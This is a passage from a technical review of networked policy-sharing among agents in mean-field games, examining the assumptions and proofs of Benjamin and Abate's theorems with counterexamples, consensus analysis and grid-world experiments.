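Private scores also compensate for a weakness of training on the average reward. Suppose 200 of the 250 robots in the original gathering task are at one corner, receiving 0.8 each, while the other 50 wander about and receive −1 each. The average reward is 0.44. Every robot records 0.44 whatever it has just done, so a wandering robot may learn that wandering is a good idea. If it went to the corner, the average would rise by only about 0.01, a change it could hardly detect while the other robots were also moving. This is the *credit-assignment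 problem*, the difficulty of working out which agent's actions brought about a shared result. With private scores, the difference between the two policies is immediately clear from the robots' own rewards of 0.8 and −1.

The agents therefore learn from the common reward but choose which policies to copy by private return. This helps the group as long as the policies with the highest private returns are also good for the other agents. An agent that does well at the others' expense also gets a high private return, and its policy spreads just as readily.

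Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, use the same adoption rule for agents that maximise their own returns. They compare it to evolutionary algorithms, where fitter candidates leave more copies, and to population-based training, where many copies of a neural network train in parallel and weak copies take over the parameters of strong ones. The agents' policies vary by chance, because each agent collects different experience and trains on random samples of it.

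The main reason to expect networked agents to outperform a central agent is that they can choose among many updates. The central agent produces one update per cycle, which will be of average quality on average. A networked population of 500 agents produces 500 updates and can pick from them. If their quality were normally distributed, the best would lie about three standard deviations above the mean. However, population-based training typically evaluates each copy in its own run, whereas these agents share one environment, so each policy's score depends on what the other 499 agents are doing at the time.

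### The assumptions of the three theorems

Benjamin and Abate prove three theorems about the benefits of this scheme. Theorem 1 compares networked agents with a central agent, and Theorems 2 and 3 compare them with independent learners. All three cover a single cycle, in which the populations start with the same freshly updated policies.

The theorems apply to games in which agent i's return has the form

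Vⁱ = h( b(πⁱ), f(nᵢ) )

b(πⁱ) is the *base quality* of agent i's policy, meaning how well the policy does regardless of how many others follow it. For example, a policy that never visits a corner has a low base quality in the gathering task. nᵢ is the number of agents, including agent i, that have the same policy as agent i. The function h rises with both inputs. In a coordination game f rises with nᵢ, and in an anti-coordination game it falls.

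| Assumption | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Networked agents estimate the mean field and the average reward accurately | 1 |
| 2 | The scores rank the policies in the same order as their true returns | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Straight after the update, no two agents have the same policy or the same return | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | The temperature makes agents likelier to adopt some policies than others | 1, 2, 3 |
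| 5 | After the communication rounds, all agents hold one policy | 1 |
| 6 | If one shared policy beats another in the finite population, it also does so in an infinite one | 1 |
| 7 | Networked agents' estimates of the mean field and the average reward are the same as independent agents' | 2, 3 |
| 8 | A gain in base quality always outweighs a loss of diversity | 3 |

Under Theorem 1, the policy that a networked population agrees on has a higher expected social welfare than the one a central agent hands out:

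E[W(π_net)] > E[W(π_cent)]

The proof has to get from scores, which the agents measure while they all follow different policies, to the return when everybody follows the same one. It goes as follows:

- The central agent is an arbitrary member of the population, so the expected score of its policy is the mean of all the scores.
- Policies with higher scores spread more easily, so the policy that prevails in the network has an expected score above the mean.
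- By Assumption 2, the prevailing policy also has a higher expected return than the central agent's while the policies are still mixed.
- By Assumption 3, every policy is unique at that point, so f has the same value, f(1), for every agent. A difference in return can therefore only come from base quality.
- When a whole population adopts one policy, f changes to f(N). It does so in both populations, so the policy with the higher base quality still has the higher return.
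- Assumption 6 carries the result over to the infinite population.

The argument also covers anti-coordination games, because a central agent destroys as much diversity as a consensus among neighbours does. Assumption 5 depends on the network and the number of rounds.

Theorems 2 and 3, which don't require consensus, state that a single communication round raises the expected population-average return above that of independent learners. The proof supposes that agent j adopts agent i's policy because i's score was higher. By the same reasoning, i's policy has the higher base quality, so the population's average base quality rises. In a coordination game, the agents also gain because two of them now share a policy. In an anti-coordination game, they lose some diversity, and Theorem 3 needs Assumption 8 to rule out a net loss.

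Assumption 8 is too strong as written, because it requires that any gain in base quality, however small, outweighs any loss of diversity, however large. If returns change smoothly with base quality, this contradicts the definition of an anti-coordination game, because a tiny gain cannot make up for a fixed loss. The proof only needs the assumption for the exchanges that agents make, where it can be reasonable. In all four of Benjamin and Abate's anti-coordination tasks, agents are penalised for moving, so early in training they gain more by copying a policy that stands still than they lose by becoming alike. Benjamin's thesis adds the condition that no agent has yet reached the highest possible base quality, and suggests that agents could stop exchanging policies once they have.

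The thesis also drops the theorems' requirement that all returns differ and weakens each ">" to "≥". The inequalities remain strict if at least one policy's base return differs from the rest.

### When only identical policies count

The definitions of the two classes count policies as alike only if they are identical, which describes the gathering task poorly. Suppose a robot stays at the north-west corner, and the policies of the other 249 robots all differ slightly from its own and from one another. If the others all come to the north-west corner too, the robot's return approaches 10. If they all go to the south-east corner, the robot is alone and its return is −10. But nᵢ is 1 in both cases, so according to the definition the two returns should be equal. The gathering task is therefore not a coordination game in the sense of the theorems.

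This problem arises routinely with neural policies. Two agents that train separately will practically never end up with the same 180,000 parameters, even if they behave almost identically. Copying produces exact matches, but the next update makes the policies slightly different again. Assumption 3 is therefore easy to satisfy, but the inference from it in the proof, that no policy benefits from the presence of others, is usually false.

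That inference protects the theorem against policies that score well only because they are popular. Suppose that, in a variant of the gathering task, a robot at the north-west corner receives three times the fraction of the population there, while rewards at the other corners are unchanged. After an update, 80% of the robots stay at the north-east corner and 20% at the north-west, all with slightly different networks. The larger group receives 0.8 per step and the smaller group 0.6, giving scores of about 7.0 and 5.3 over 20 steps, so the robots copy the north-east policies. They end up with a reward of 1 per step, although they could have had 3. Benjamin notes that Assumption 3 is there to exclude this kind of case, in which a common but inferior policy displaces a rarer and better one, but it does so only for policies that are exactly the same.

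Benjamin suggests replacing exact equality with a measure of similarity, or with labels for the strategically important parts of a policy. "Goes to the north-east corner" could be such a label. That would fit the gathering task much better, but one step of the proof would no longer hold, because policies would not start out equally unaligned. A higher score could then reflect either quality or popularity.

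### Scores that depend on where an agent stands

Assumption 2 can fail even when popularity plays no part. Benjamin and Abate define the true return from a starting cell drawn from a common distribution, but agents in a continuous run compute their scores from their current positions. For example, if 80% of the population is at the north-west corner of the larger grid, two robots with the same policy, "walk to the north-west corner and stay there", can get very different scores. A robot already at the corner scores 7.0. A robot that starts 25 moves away incurs the penalty on all 20 steps and scores −8.8. Neighbours will prefer the first robot's policy to the second's, although the two are identical.

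Copying a neighbour's policy can have no effect. If all the robots follow the policy of going to the nearest corner, the robots in the largest of the four groups score highest. A robot in a smaller group that copies one of them gets the policy it already had, so it stays in its corner unless a later update produces a policy that sends it elsewhere.

Selection still works, though less well, when the scores are merely noisy. Benjamin argues that better policies are still likelier to spread as long as they are likelier to get higher scores. In the bell-curve example, if random errors in the scores are as large as the differences in quality between policies, the policy with the highest score out of 500 is about 2.1 standard deviations better than the mean, instead of the 3.0 it would be without errors. If the errors are ten times as large as the differences in quality, the advantage shrinks to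 0.3. Differences in the agents' locations can easily cause errors of that size late in training, when their policies are nearly alike.

### A badly placed hub

The proof of Theorem 1 also relies on the claim that the prevailing policy has an above-average score in expectation. Benjamin and Abate assert this for any temperature at which agents are more likely to adopt some policies than others, and Benjamin's thesis repeats it for every positive temperature. The claim is true when agents always adopt the policy with the highest score they receive and have enough rounds to reach consensus on a connected network. At higher temperatures, whether it holds depends on which agents are connected to each other.

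Suppose five agents form a star, with one hub linked to four others that have no links among themselves. The hub's policy scores 0. The other four policies score very nearly 1, with tiny differences that make all the scores distinct. The mean score is about 0.8.

If the temperature is very high, the agents choose almost at random, the hub among five policies and each outer agent between its own and the hub's. Physicists and computer scientists call this process of copying a randomly chosen neighbour the *voter model*. *Voter Model with Arbitrary Degree Dependence* (2013) gives an opinion's chance of eventually winning as its share of the population, with each holder weighted by its number of links. *Voter Model Meets Rumour Spreading* (2025) credits Hassin and Peleg with the winning probabilities for networks with two-way links.

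In the star, each agent also chooses from its own policy, which counts as a link to itself. The hub therefore has a weight of 5 and each outer agent a weight of 2, for a total of 13. After one round, the hub has kept its own policy with probability 1/5, and each outer agent has adopted it with probability ½. The expected weight behind the hub's policy is

5 × 1/5 + 4 × 2 × ½ = 5

which is what it was before. The same holds in every later round, whatever has happened so far. In the end the weight is either 13, if the hub's policy prevails, or 0, if it disappears. For the expected weight to stay at 5, the hub's policy must prevail with probability 5/13, or 38%. The expected score of the prevailing policy is then 8/13, or about 0.62, well below the mean of 0.8. An arbitrary central agent would do better.

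*Global Majority Consensus by Local Majority Polling on Graphs* (2012) makes a similar point about the voter model, where a minority opinion is more likely to win if its holders have many links. The hub in the star has one of the five policies, but every other agent is linked to it.

The temperature needed to break the inequality depends on the gap between the scores. With scores of 0 and 1, the inequality holds at a temperature of 4 but fails at 5, where the hub's policy prevails about 22% of the time and the expected score is 0.78. At a temperature of 1, the hub's policy prevails less than 1% of the time. Benjamin and Abate never use a temperature above 1. At that temperature, the hub can do harm only if the scores differ by less than about 0.25, and the agents would then lose very little by choosing the wrong policy.

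Theorem 2 is more fragile, because one round gives the better policies little time to spread. At a temperature of 1, the hub almost always gives up its poor policy in the first round, but each outer agent adopts that policy with probability 27%, and the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The score falls at any temperature above about 0.84. Benjamin and Abate use temperatures in this range, and their standard setting is one round. If the agents gain little from having the same policy, the population-average return also falls, even though all the theorem's premises hold. Theorem 3 depends on the same step.

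The error in the proof is the claim that an agent adopts a policy only if it has a higher score. At a positive temperature, an agent sometimes adopts a worse one. However, the expected score of the policy an agent adopts is at least the plain average of the scores it can choose from. This leads to a weaker result for any fixed network in which links work both ways. If each agent is weighted by the number of policies it can choose from, including its own, the weighted average of the scores never falls in expectation from one round to the next, because the number of policies an agent can choose from equals the number of agents that can choose its policy. Once the agents agree, the weighted average is the score of their shared policy, so the expected score of that policy is at least the weighted average of the original scores.

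The inequality in Theorem 1's proof holds at any finite temperature if all agents have the same number of neighbours, as in a ring or a fully connected network, because the weighted average then equals the plain one. In that case it holds for true returns as well as scores, provided the two rank the policies in the same order. The inequality also holds if agents with many neighbours score at least as well as the rest.

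Whether the communication network helps agents adopt better policies depends on the task. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, agents communicate with any agent within range, so those in a crowd have the most neighbours. In the gathering task, crowded agents also score highest, so the network helps other agents adopt the better policies. In a task where agents should spread out, crowded agents score lowest, yet their policies reach the most neighbours.

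### What remains unproved

Even where all the premises hold, the theorems compare only the options available within one cycle. If all 500 updates lower the return, the networked agents adopt one of the less harmful ones, and their return still falls. They cannot go back to their earlier policies, because they broadcast only their new ones. Many evolutionary algorithms avoid this by keeping the best earlier candidate available for selection. The theorems also can't be applied cycle after cycle to show that a networked population stays ahead of a central-agent population, because the two start from the same policies only in the first cycle.

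No theorem in this line of work shows that the agents converge to the social optimum. Benjamin and Abate leave convergence and sample complexity (the amount of experience needed) to future work. Benjamin's later thesis lists both as open for mean-field control and for mean-field games with neural networks. The 2026 paper on games proves only a result like Theorem 1, and the proof relies on the same claim that the prevailing policy scores above average.

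The thesis does prove a convergence bound for mean-field games in which agents keep their Q-functions in tables. It builds on the analysis by Yardim and colleagues, in which every update is a contraction towards a single Nash equilibrium. After K cycles, the expected distance between an agent's policy and the equilibrium policy is at most

2Lᴷ + χ/(1 − L) + ξ Σ Lᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ E[Δₖ]

where L is the factor, below 1, by which an update shrinks distances, χ and ξ are constants, and the sum runs over the cycles k from 1 to K − 1. Δₖ is the *policy divergence* in cycle k, the total distance between the agents' policies and a reference policy. Copying reduces Δₖ, so the bound for networked agents lies between the bound for independent learners and the bound for a central agent, for which Δₖ is zero.

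This result holds even when policies' scores are unrelated to their performance, so the networked agents gain only because their policies diverge less, not because they select better ones. Under this bound, they can match a central agent but never outperform it, and the equilibrium they approach may not be the social optimum.

The 1/√N error bounds for mean-field control show only that a good shared policy exists. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2026) proves such a bound for agents that each receive their own observations of a shared hidden state. The error in this bound also grows exponentially with the number of past observations the policy uses. A convergence proof for policy adoption would also have to show that some agent discovers such a policy and that the others recognise its value.

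The variant of the gathering task shows why the last part is hard. Suppose all 250 robots on the smaller grid have settled at the north-east corner and receive 1 per step, although they would receive 3 if they were all at the north-west corner. Moving there together would raise their return from 10 to about 11, despite the penalties along the way. Now suppose one robot's update happens to produce a policy that takes it to the north-west corner. The robot incurs the penalty on the way and again when it arrives alone, so it scores about −7 while the others score close to 9. None of its neighbours copies the policy, and the robot itself almost certainly abandons it in the next communication round.

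## What the network must be like for one policy to reach every agent

A good policy can help the whole population only if it reaches every agent. The theorem that compares networked agents with a central agent assumes that all the agents hold one policy after their communication rounds. Whether they do depends on the network, the number of rounds and the adoption temperature. Control engineers have studied the simplest case, called *max-consensus*, in which every agent always takes the highest value it receives.

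### Spreading the highest score

Suppose that every agent has a different score and that the adoption temperature is close to zero. In each communication round, agent i replaces its score xᵢ with the highest one it can find,

xᵢ ← max xⱼ

where j runs over agent i's neighbours and agent i itself. It also adopts the policy that comes with that score. After one round, each agent holds the best policy that started within one link of it, after two rounds the best from within two links, and so on. On a fixed connected network, the best policy therefore reaches every agent within as many rounds as the diameter, and after that nothing changes.

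*Max-consensus in a max-plus algebraic setting* (2009) analyses this process on networks whose links never change. A sequel by Monajemi Nejad, Attia and Raisch, also titled *Max-Consensus in a Max-Plus Algebraic Setting*, summarises the earlier results and extends them to changing networks. It gives the example of a group that wants to meet as early as possible. Each member needs some minimum time to reach the meeting place, so the earliest time that suits everybody is the largest of these minimums. The members can find it without a joint call if each keeps raising its estimate to the largest one it hears.

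In this example, five agents are in a line, each linked only to its neighbours. The table gives their scores from left to right when the best policy starts at one end and when it starts in the middle.

| Rounds | Best at one end | Distinct policies | Best in the middle | Distinct policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 3 |
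| 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |

If a policy travels one link per round, the best policy in a line of five agents takes four rounds to reach everyone from an end and two from the middle. An engineer who doesn't know which agent will have the best policy has to allow as many rounds as the network's diameter, the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. The diameter is four in this line and can be as large as N − 1 in a network of N agents.

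With max-consensus, central-agent learning can also be a special case of networked learning. If each agent uses a unique number as its score and the central agent has the highest, the central agent's policy spreads to every agent after enough rounds. Engineers use the same procedure to elect a leader in a network without a central computer.

For one policy to reach every agent, the agents' scores must be different. If two agents tie for the highest score with different policies, the population can agree on the score and still hold both policies. There must also be a path for messages from every agent to every other, even if some links are one-way. If the robot with the best policy can receive but not transmit because its battery is low, it keeps that policy while all the others agree on the second best.

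### When the links change

Moving robots may form a network that is only jointly connected. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are linked in odd rounds, and agents 2 and 3 in even rounds. If agent 1 has the best policy, agent 2 receives it in the first round and agent 3 in the second. If agent 3 has the best policy, it has no link in the first round, so agent 2 receives the policy in the second and agent 1 in the third. Three rounds are therefore enough wherever the best policy starts.

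Monajemi Nejad and colleagues track this with *max-plus algebra*, in which "adding" two numbers means taking the larger one and "multiplying" them means adding them. They describe each round's network by a matrix with 0 where one agent can receive from another (or from itself) and −∞ everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices of successive rounds shows whose scores can have reached whom. In the example, the product after two rounds has one −∞ left, because agent 3's score cannot yet have reached agent 1, and after three rounds it has none. Agreement is guaranteed for any scores exactly when no −∞ is left. *Tropical Algebraic approach to Consensus over Networks* (2011) uses the same algebra under another name to give necessary and sufficient conditions for fixed and changing networks.

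To be certain of reaching agreement, the agents need the network to be jointly connected repeatedly, not just once. Suppose the link between agents 2 and 3 works in the first round and only the link between 1 and 2 works from then on. The combined links join all three agents, but agent 1's policy can never reach agent 3. Monajemi Nejad and colleagues prove that if the combined links join all the agents, *some* order of the networks produces agreement.

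How often it must recur depends on whether the same links recur. Divide the rounds into successive sets of ω rounds, each of them jointly connected. If the combined links are the same in every set, the best policy travels at least one link further in each, so the agents agree within

d × ω

rounds, where d is the diameter of the combined network. In the example this is 2 × 2 = 4. The agents need all four rounds if the order of the two links is reversed in the second pair, because agent 3's policy then reaches agent 2 in the second round and agent 1 only in the fourth.

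If the combined links differ from set to set, the bound is much weaker. Some link in each set must join an agent that holds the best policy to one that doesn't, so each set adds at least one agent until all have it, and (N − 1) × ω rounds always suffice. Monajemi Nejad and colleagues prove this for ω = 1, where the network is connected in every round. They also state a tighter bound, that the agents never need more rounds than the largest diameter of any single network. Benjamin similarly claims that agents with jointly connected sets never need more sets than the largest diameter of any set's combined links.

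Both claims fail for a star whose centre changes. Suppose five agents form a star in every round, only one starts with the best policy, and each new centre is an agent that doesn't yet have it. The centre receives the best policy from an outer agent, but the outer agents receive only the policy the centre held at the start of the round. Only one more agent gains the best policy in each round, so reaching all five takes four rounds, although every star has a diameter of two. With 250 agents it would take 249 rounds.

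Links may also fail at random, a case that Benjamin leaves to future work. If only one of the two links among the three agents works in each round, each equally likely, agent 1's policy takes four rounds on average to reach agent 3. No number of rounds guarantees that it arrives, but the chance that it has not arrived after ten rounds is only about 1%.

### Random choices and permanent splits

A temperature above zero has a similar effect even when the links never change. Suppose two linked agents hold policies with scores of 5.2 and 5.0, and the temperature is 0.1. Each agent chooses the better policy with probability 88%. After one round, both hold the better policy 78% of the time, both hold the worse one 1% of the time, and they still disagree 21% of the time. The chance of disagreement falls to about 1% after three rounds but never reaches zero. Once the agents agree, they stay in agreement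 until the next update, because neither has another policy to choose from.

Random choices can greatly delay agreement in a large population. If 250 agents can all hear one another, one round is enough for them to agree at a temperature close to zero. They need about 500 rounds on average if the temperature is so high that each agent picks a policy at random.

If the network is permanently split, each part settles on its own best policy, and the best policy in the whole population never leaves the part where it started, however many rounds the agents communicate. This can happen with the 60–40 split in the gathering task. If the broadcast range is short, the 150 robots at one corner cannot reach the 100 at the other, seven cells away. Separated robots could meet by moving, since each robot can take a step after every communication round, but robots whose policy is to stay at their corner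 won't.

### How disagreement biases learning

Agents that all pursue their own returns might seem to have no need of a common policy. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, explain why disagreement can still slow them down. They start from a lemma by Yardim and colleagues about the error in each agent's estimated Q-function, Q̂ⁱ:

E[ max |Q̂ⁱ − Q*| ] ≤ ε + O( 1/√N + Δ/N + ‖πⁱ − π̄‖ )

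Here π̄ is a reference policy, and Q* is the Q-function that an agent would have if the whole population followed π̄ and had settled into a stable distribution. The maximum runs over all states and actions, and ‖πⁱ − π̄‖ is the distance between agent i's policy and the reference policy. Δ is again the policy divergence. Each term comes from a different source:

- ε is ordinary estimation error, which the agent can reduce by gathering more experience.
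- 1/√N is the error from treating a finite population as infinite.
- Δ/N arises because the other agents follow different policies, which changes the population's distribution and therefore the rewards.
- ‖πⁱ − π̄‖ arises because the agent's own experience reflects its own policy instead of π̄.

More experience does not remove the last two. Suppose π̄ is the policy "go to the north-east corner and stay there", but 40% of the robots go to the north-west corner instead. The largest possible distance between two policies is 2, so Δ/N is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A robot at the north-east corner learns that staying is worth 6. That is correct for the population as it is, but if all the robots followed π̄, staying would be worth 10. (The gathering task does not meet the lemma's conditions, but it shows where the bias comes from.)

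If all the agents hold the same policy, that policy can serve as the reference, and both terms disappear. The agents then learn about the same situation, and their next updates are less likely to make their policies diverge.

These errors accumulate over the learning cycles. In the convergence bound given earlier, the divergence after cycle k has weight ξLᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, where L is the factor by which each update shrinks distances. With L = ½, the effect of a divergence halves with every later cycle. If the divergence is D in every cycle, the contributions add up to almost 2ξD over many cycles. The bound omits the divergence after the final cycle because no agent learns from it.

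### Three theorems about communication

Benjamin and Abate derive Theorems 3.5 to 3.7 from this argument. All three rely on the demanding conditions of Yardim and colleagues, including a unique equilibrium policy π* and updates that bring any two policies closer together.

Theorem 3.5 covers agents that adopt their neighbours' policies completely at random. After K cycles, the expected distance between each agent's policy and π* is at most ε + O(1/√N), the same guarantee as for independent learners. Random adoption changes which agents hold which policies but does not bring the policies closer to π* on average.

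Theorem 3.6 covers agents with a finite temperature above zero and scores that are unique but unrelated to the quality of the policies. A score might be a random number or the agent's index. The theorem orders the upper bounds on the distance to π* for the three kinds of population:

central agent ≤ networked ≤ independent = ε + O(1/√N)

In the proof, copying reduces divergence by reducing the number of distinct policies. Random copying does this too, so the argument does not cleanly separate the two theorems. Two linked agents that each choose at random between their two policies agree after one round half the time. Theorem 3.5 is correct, but its guarantee does not account for this reduction.

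Divergence can rise even as the number of distinct policies falls. Suppose five agents in a line have scores of 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1, and the policy with the score of 4 is very different from the other four, which are nearly identical. At first, only one agent's policy differs much from the best one, but after one round three agents hold that unusual policy. The theorem avoids this problem on average because its scores are unrelated to the policies, so an unusual policy is no more likely than any other to have a high score.

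The ordering also applies only to upper bounds. A central agent has the lowest guaranteed maximum error, but not necessarily the lowest actual error. Benjamin and Abate nevertheless infer from the lemma that the agents' actual Q-estimates follow the same order.

Theorem 3.7 adds the number of communication rounds, C, and the diameter of the network, d. It assumes that the network is connected and does not change during the C rounds, that its diameter is the same in every cycle, and that the temperature is close to zero. The result amounts to

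networked bound − central bound ≈ f × (independent bound − central bound)

where f = (1 − 1/d)ᶜ if C is smaller than d, and f = 0 otherwise. With no communication, f is 1 and the agents have the guarantee of independent learners. With at least as many rounds as the diameter, they have the guarantee of a central agent, and further rounds change nothing. On the line of five agents, one round closes a quarter of the gap according to the formula.

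### How accurate the factor is

Benjamin and Abate derive the factor from the 2009 work on max-consensus, which they cite for a convergence rate of 1/d. They take this rate to mean that the number of distinct policies falls by a fraction of about 1/d in every round, and they assume that the divergence falls at the same rate. Because a fractional decrease each round would never bring the divergence to zero, they add the condition that it is zero once C reaches d.

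The line of five agents shows how rough this is. When the best policy starts at one end, the number of distinct policies falls by 20% in the first round, 25% in the second, 33% in the third and 50% in the fourth. If the policies are equally far apart on average, the expected divergence from the best policy is proportional to the number of agents that don't yet hold it. The table compares the formula with the share of the other four agents that still lack the best policy.

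| Rounds | Formula for d = 4 | Best at one end | Best in the middle | Average over all five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because when scores are unrelated, every agent is equally likely to have the highest. For the line, the formula is too pessimistic after every round except the last. Its value always stays above 1/e, or 37%, until the last round, when it drops to zero.

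A policy spreads differently when a thin chain of robots joins two large groups. Suppose each group has 120 robots that can all hear one another, and the chain has ten. The network's diameter is 13. If the best policy starts with an ordinary member of one group, that whole group has it after one round, but almost all of the other group gets it only in the thirteenth. After 12 rounds, 48% of the robots that didn't start with the policy still lack it, whereas the formula gives 38%.

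On the gathering task's grid, the formula is roughly right for one round but underestimates the spread after four. If the robots fill the eight-by-eight grid evenly and each can reach the eight cells around its own, the diameter is 7. The formula then gives a 14% reduction in the gap after one round, when the best policy has reached 12% of the robots on average. After four rounds, the formula gives a 46% reduction, but the policy has reached 66% of the robots.

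The derivation also assumes that networked agents' policies have diverged as much as independent agents' policies before the communication step in each cycle. But networked agents that agreed in one cycle start the next with identical policies, so their policies would usually be closer together after the update than those of independent agents. The formula may therefore understate the value of communication.

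For networks that are only jointly connected, Benjamin and Abate replace d with the average diameter of the combined links times the average number of networks in each jointly connected set. For the three agents with alternating links, this gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the formula leaves 56% of the gap after two rounds. If each agent is equally likely to have the best policy, an average of 17% of the other agents actually still lack it at that point.

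### The policy that the agents approach

Under these bounds, a network can at best match a central agent. If all the agents adopt a single agent's policy in each cycle, and that agent changes from cycle to cycle, they do the same as a central-agent population whose learner changes every cycle.

The agents approach π*, the only equilibrium of a mean-field game, but π* may not be the social optimum. It can be a poor outcome, as when a strong regulariser left agents choosing east or west at random. In such cases, a better network only brings the agents to π* sooner.

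Benjamin and Abate also prove that the agents' policies change less and less from one cycle to the next, which eases the moving-target problem. After k cycles, each policy is expected to lie within a distance εₖ of π*, plus the usual error of order 1/√N, so two successive policies differ by at most the sum of these distances. In their analysis, εₖ is 8Lᵏ. With L = ½, successive policies differ by no more than 0.012 after ten cycles, ignoring the 1/√N error. The bound is uninformative for the first two cycles because it exceeds 2, the largest possible distance.

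### Why the guarantees are too slow to use

The guarantees require very small learning rates. In update m of a cycle, each agent corrects its Q-function with a learning rate of

2 / ((1 − γ)(t₀ + m − 1)), where t₀ = 16(1 + γ)² / ((1 − γ) δ p)²

Here p is the smallest probability with which an agent takes any action, and δ is the smallest probability of finding it in any given state after enough steps. In the gathering task, p can be at most 1/5, because there are five moves, and δ at most 1/64, because there are 64 cells. With γ = 0.9, t₀ is then at least 590 million, and the first learning rate is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁸.

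With learning rates this small, one of Benjamin's 500-step learning cycles would remove less than 0.002% of the error in an estimate, even if every step involved the same cell and move. The theory also requires agents to wait several steps between corrections.

Benjamin found that with these algorithms, central-agent, networked and independent populations all improved their returns only after so many steps that a run would take days or weeks on an ordinary computer. He therefore raised the learning rate and added the reuse of stored steps and the return-based scores described earlier. These changes made learning fast enough to test, but the guarantees in the three theorems no longer apply to the changed algorithm.

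## Tests of policy adoption in simulated populations and robots

The practical algorithms have no guarantees, so the case for copying neighbours rests on experiments. Benjamin and Abate ran theirs with simulated agents on a grid, as did Benjamin in the later thesis. Both works present their results as curves without tables of returns, so readers can see which populations did better but have to judge the size of a gap by eye.

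### Gathering on a small grid

Benjamin used 250 agents on the eight-by-eight grid to test the algorithms that keep Q-values in tables. The two tasks were gathering and *cluster*. In *cluster*, an agent's reward is the logarithm of the fraction of the population on its cell, so the agents can gather on any of the 64 cells. They usually gathered in a corner. An agent in a corner stays there on three of its five moves (staying put, or walking into either wall), so wandering agents collect in corners before they have learned anything. Networked agents had one communication round per cycle, and most settings ran ten times with different random seeds.

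None of the populations improved noticeably in 400 cycles with the algorithm that the theorems cover, which uses each step once and then discards it. Storing and reusing the steps raised the number of corrections per cycle from 500 to 50,000. The central-agent and networked populations then learned, but independent agents still hardly improved. In the cluster task, every networked population except the one with the shortest broadcast range did about as well as the central-agent population.

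Benjamin describes three ways in which a population can fall short of the best outcome:

- The agents wander for ever, because no cell attracts enough of them to stand out.
- They split into groups that never discover one another.
- They move together but keep changing their destination.

The independent agents were probably wandering. If 250 agents spread evenly over the grid in the cluster task, each receives a rescaled reward of about 0.25 per step, for a return of 2.5 out of a possible 10. No agent gains by staying in one place, because every cell is equally crowded. Central-agent populations may change destination repeatedly, because all agents follow one learner, whose preferred corner can change from one cycle to the next.

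Papers on mean-field games usually report *exploitability*, the most that one agent could gain by changing only its own policy. It is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including those with low returns. For example, the 60–40 split between two corners has zero exploitability and a return of 5.2. In Benjamin's gathering task, agents with the shortest range ended with about the same exploitability as independent agents but a higher return. The estimates of exploitability are also rough, because they come from freezing all the other agents and letting one learn alone for 40 cycles, and agents learn poorly alone in these tests.

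Returns could also level off while the agents' policies stayed different, especially among independent learners. This is partly because the distance between two policies is measured only at the state where they differ most. For example, two robots that both stay at the north-west corner may have policies that choose opposite moves in a cell neither will visit again. The distance between their policies is then the maximum possible, although the robots behave identically.

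### Copying with and without selection

One of Benjamin's tests nearly separates the benefit of agreement from the benefit of choosing good policies. In the standard setting, the adoption temperature grows tenfold every ten cycles. In a 200-cycle run it starts at 10⁻¹⁶ and passes 1 at about cycle 150, so the agents nearly always adopt the highest-scoring policy in range for the first three quarters of the run.

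The test instead fixed the temperature at 100 throughout. Scores in these tasks lie between 0 and 10, so an agent was at most 11% more likely to adopt the best policy than the worst, which made copying almost random. In the gathering task, the networked agents then did no better than independent ones. In the cluster task, several networked populations still earned higher returns than independent agents, but they fell behind the central-agent population they had previously matched. Random copying does reduce the number of different policies, which seems to have helped in the cluster task, but most of the advantage came from favouring higher-scoring policies.

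Broadcast range mattered more on a larger grid. On 16 by 16 cells, only the two longest ranges, 0.8 and 1.0 of the grid's diagonal, beat independent learning in the gathering task, while the other three did about as well as independent agents. Neighbouring corners on that grid are 15 cells apart. A range of 0.6 covers 12.7 cells and a range of 0.8 covers 17, so groups that have settled at different corners can receive each other's broadcasts only at the two longest ranges. This can't be the whole explanation, because the proportions are the same on the smaller grid, where shorter ranges also helped. But agents there are four times as dense and have less far to walk, so they have more chances to meet before they settle.

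### Failed updates and new arrivals

Benjamin also tested how the three set-ups handle disruption. In the first test, mentioned earlier, each policy update fails with a probability of one half. In the cluster task, the networked agents outperformed the central-agent population, which they had only matched when no updates failed. In the gathering task, networked populations of every range learned faster than the central-agent population for long periods.

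In another experiment, 200 untrained agents joined 50 that had been learning as usual. In the gathering task, the newcomers set independent learners back badly. The central-agent population took a considerable time to recover, while the networked population with the longest range showed no disturbance. In the cluster task, the independent agents' return rose when the newcomers arrived, but this was misleading, because they had learned nothing and simply had more agents to share a cell with.

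These experiments cover failures in which an agent keeps a policy that used to work, but not those in which an agent broadcasts a bad policy with a falsely high score, for example because its reward sensor is broken. At a temperature near zero, every agent in range would adopt that policy. The thesis leaves malfunctioning and adversarial communication to future work.

### Six cooperative tasks

For mean-field control, Benjamin and Abate ran each of six tasks five times, with the 500 agents, 20-by-20 grid and 150 learning cycles described earlier. In the table, μ is the fraction of the population on the agent's own cell, and the rewards are shown before rescaling to the range 0 to 1.

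| Task | What the group should do | Reward of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Gather on any one cell | ln μ |
| Target selection | Gather at one of four corners | μ at a corner with company, otherwise −1 |
| Disperse | Spread over the whole grid | −ln μ if it stays still, otherwise −1 |
| Target coverage | Spread over the four corners | −ln μ if it stays still at a corner, otherwise −1 |
| Beach bar | Settle round a central point without crowding | Closeness to the point − ln μ if it stays still, otherwise −1 |
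| Shape formation | Spread round a ring | −ln μ if it stays still on the ring, otherwise −1 |

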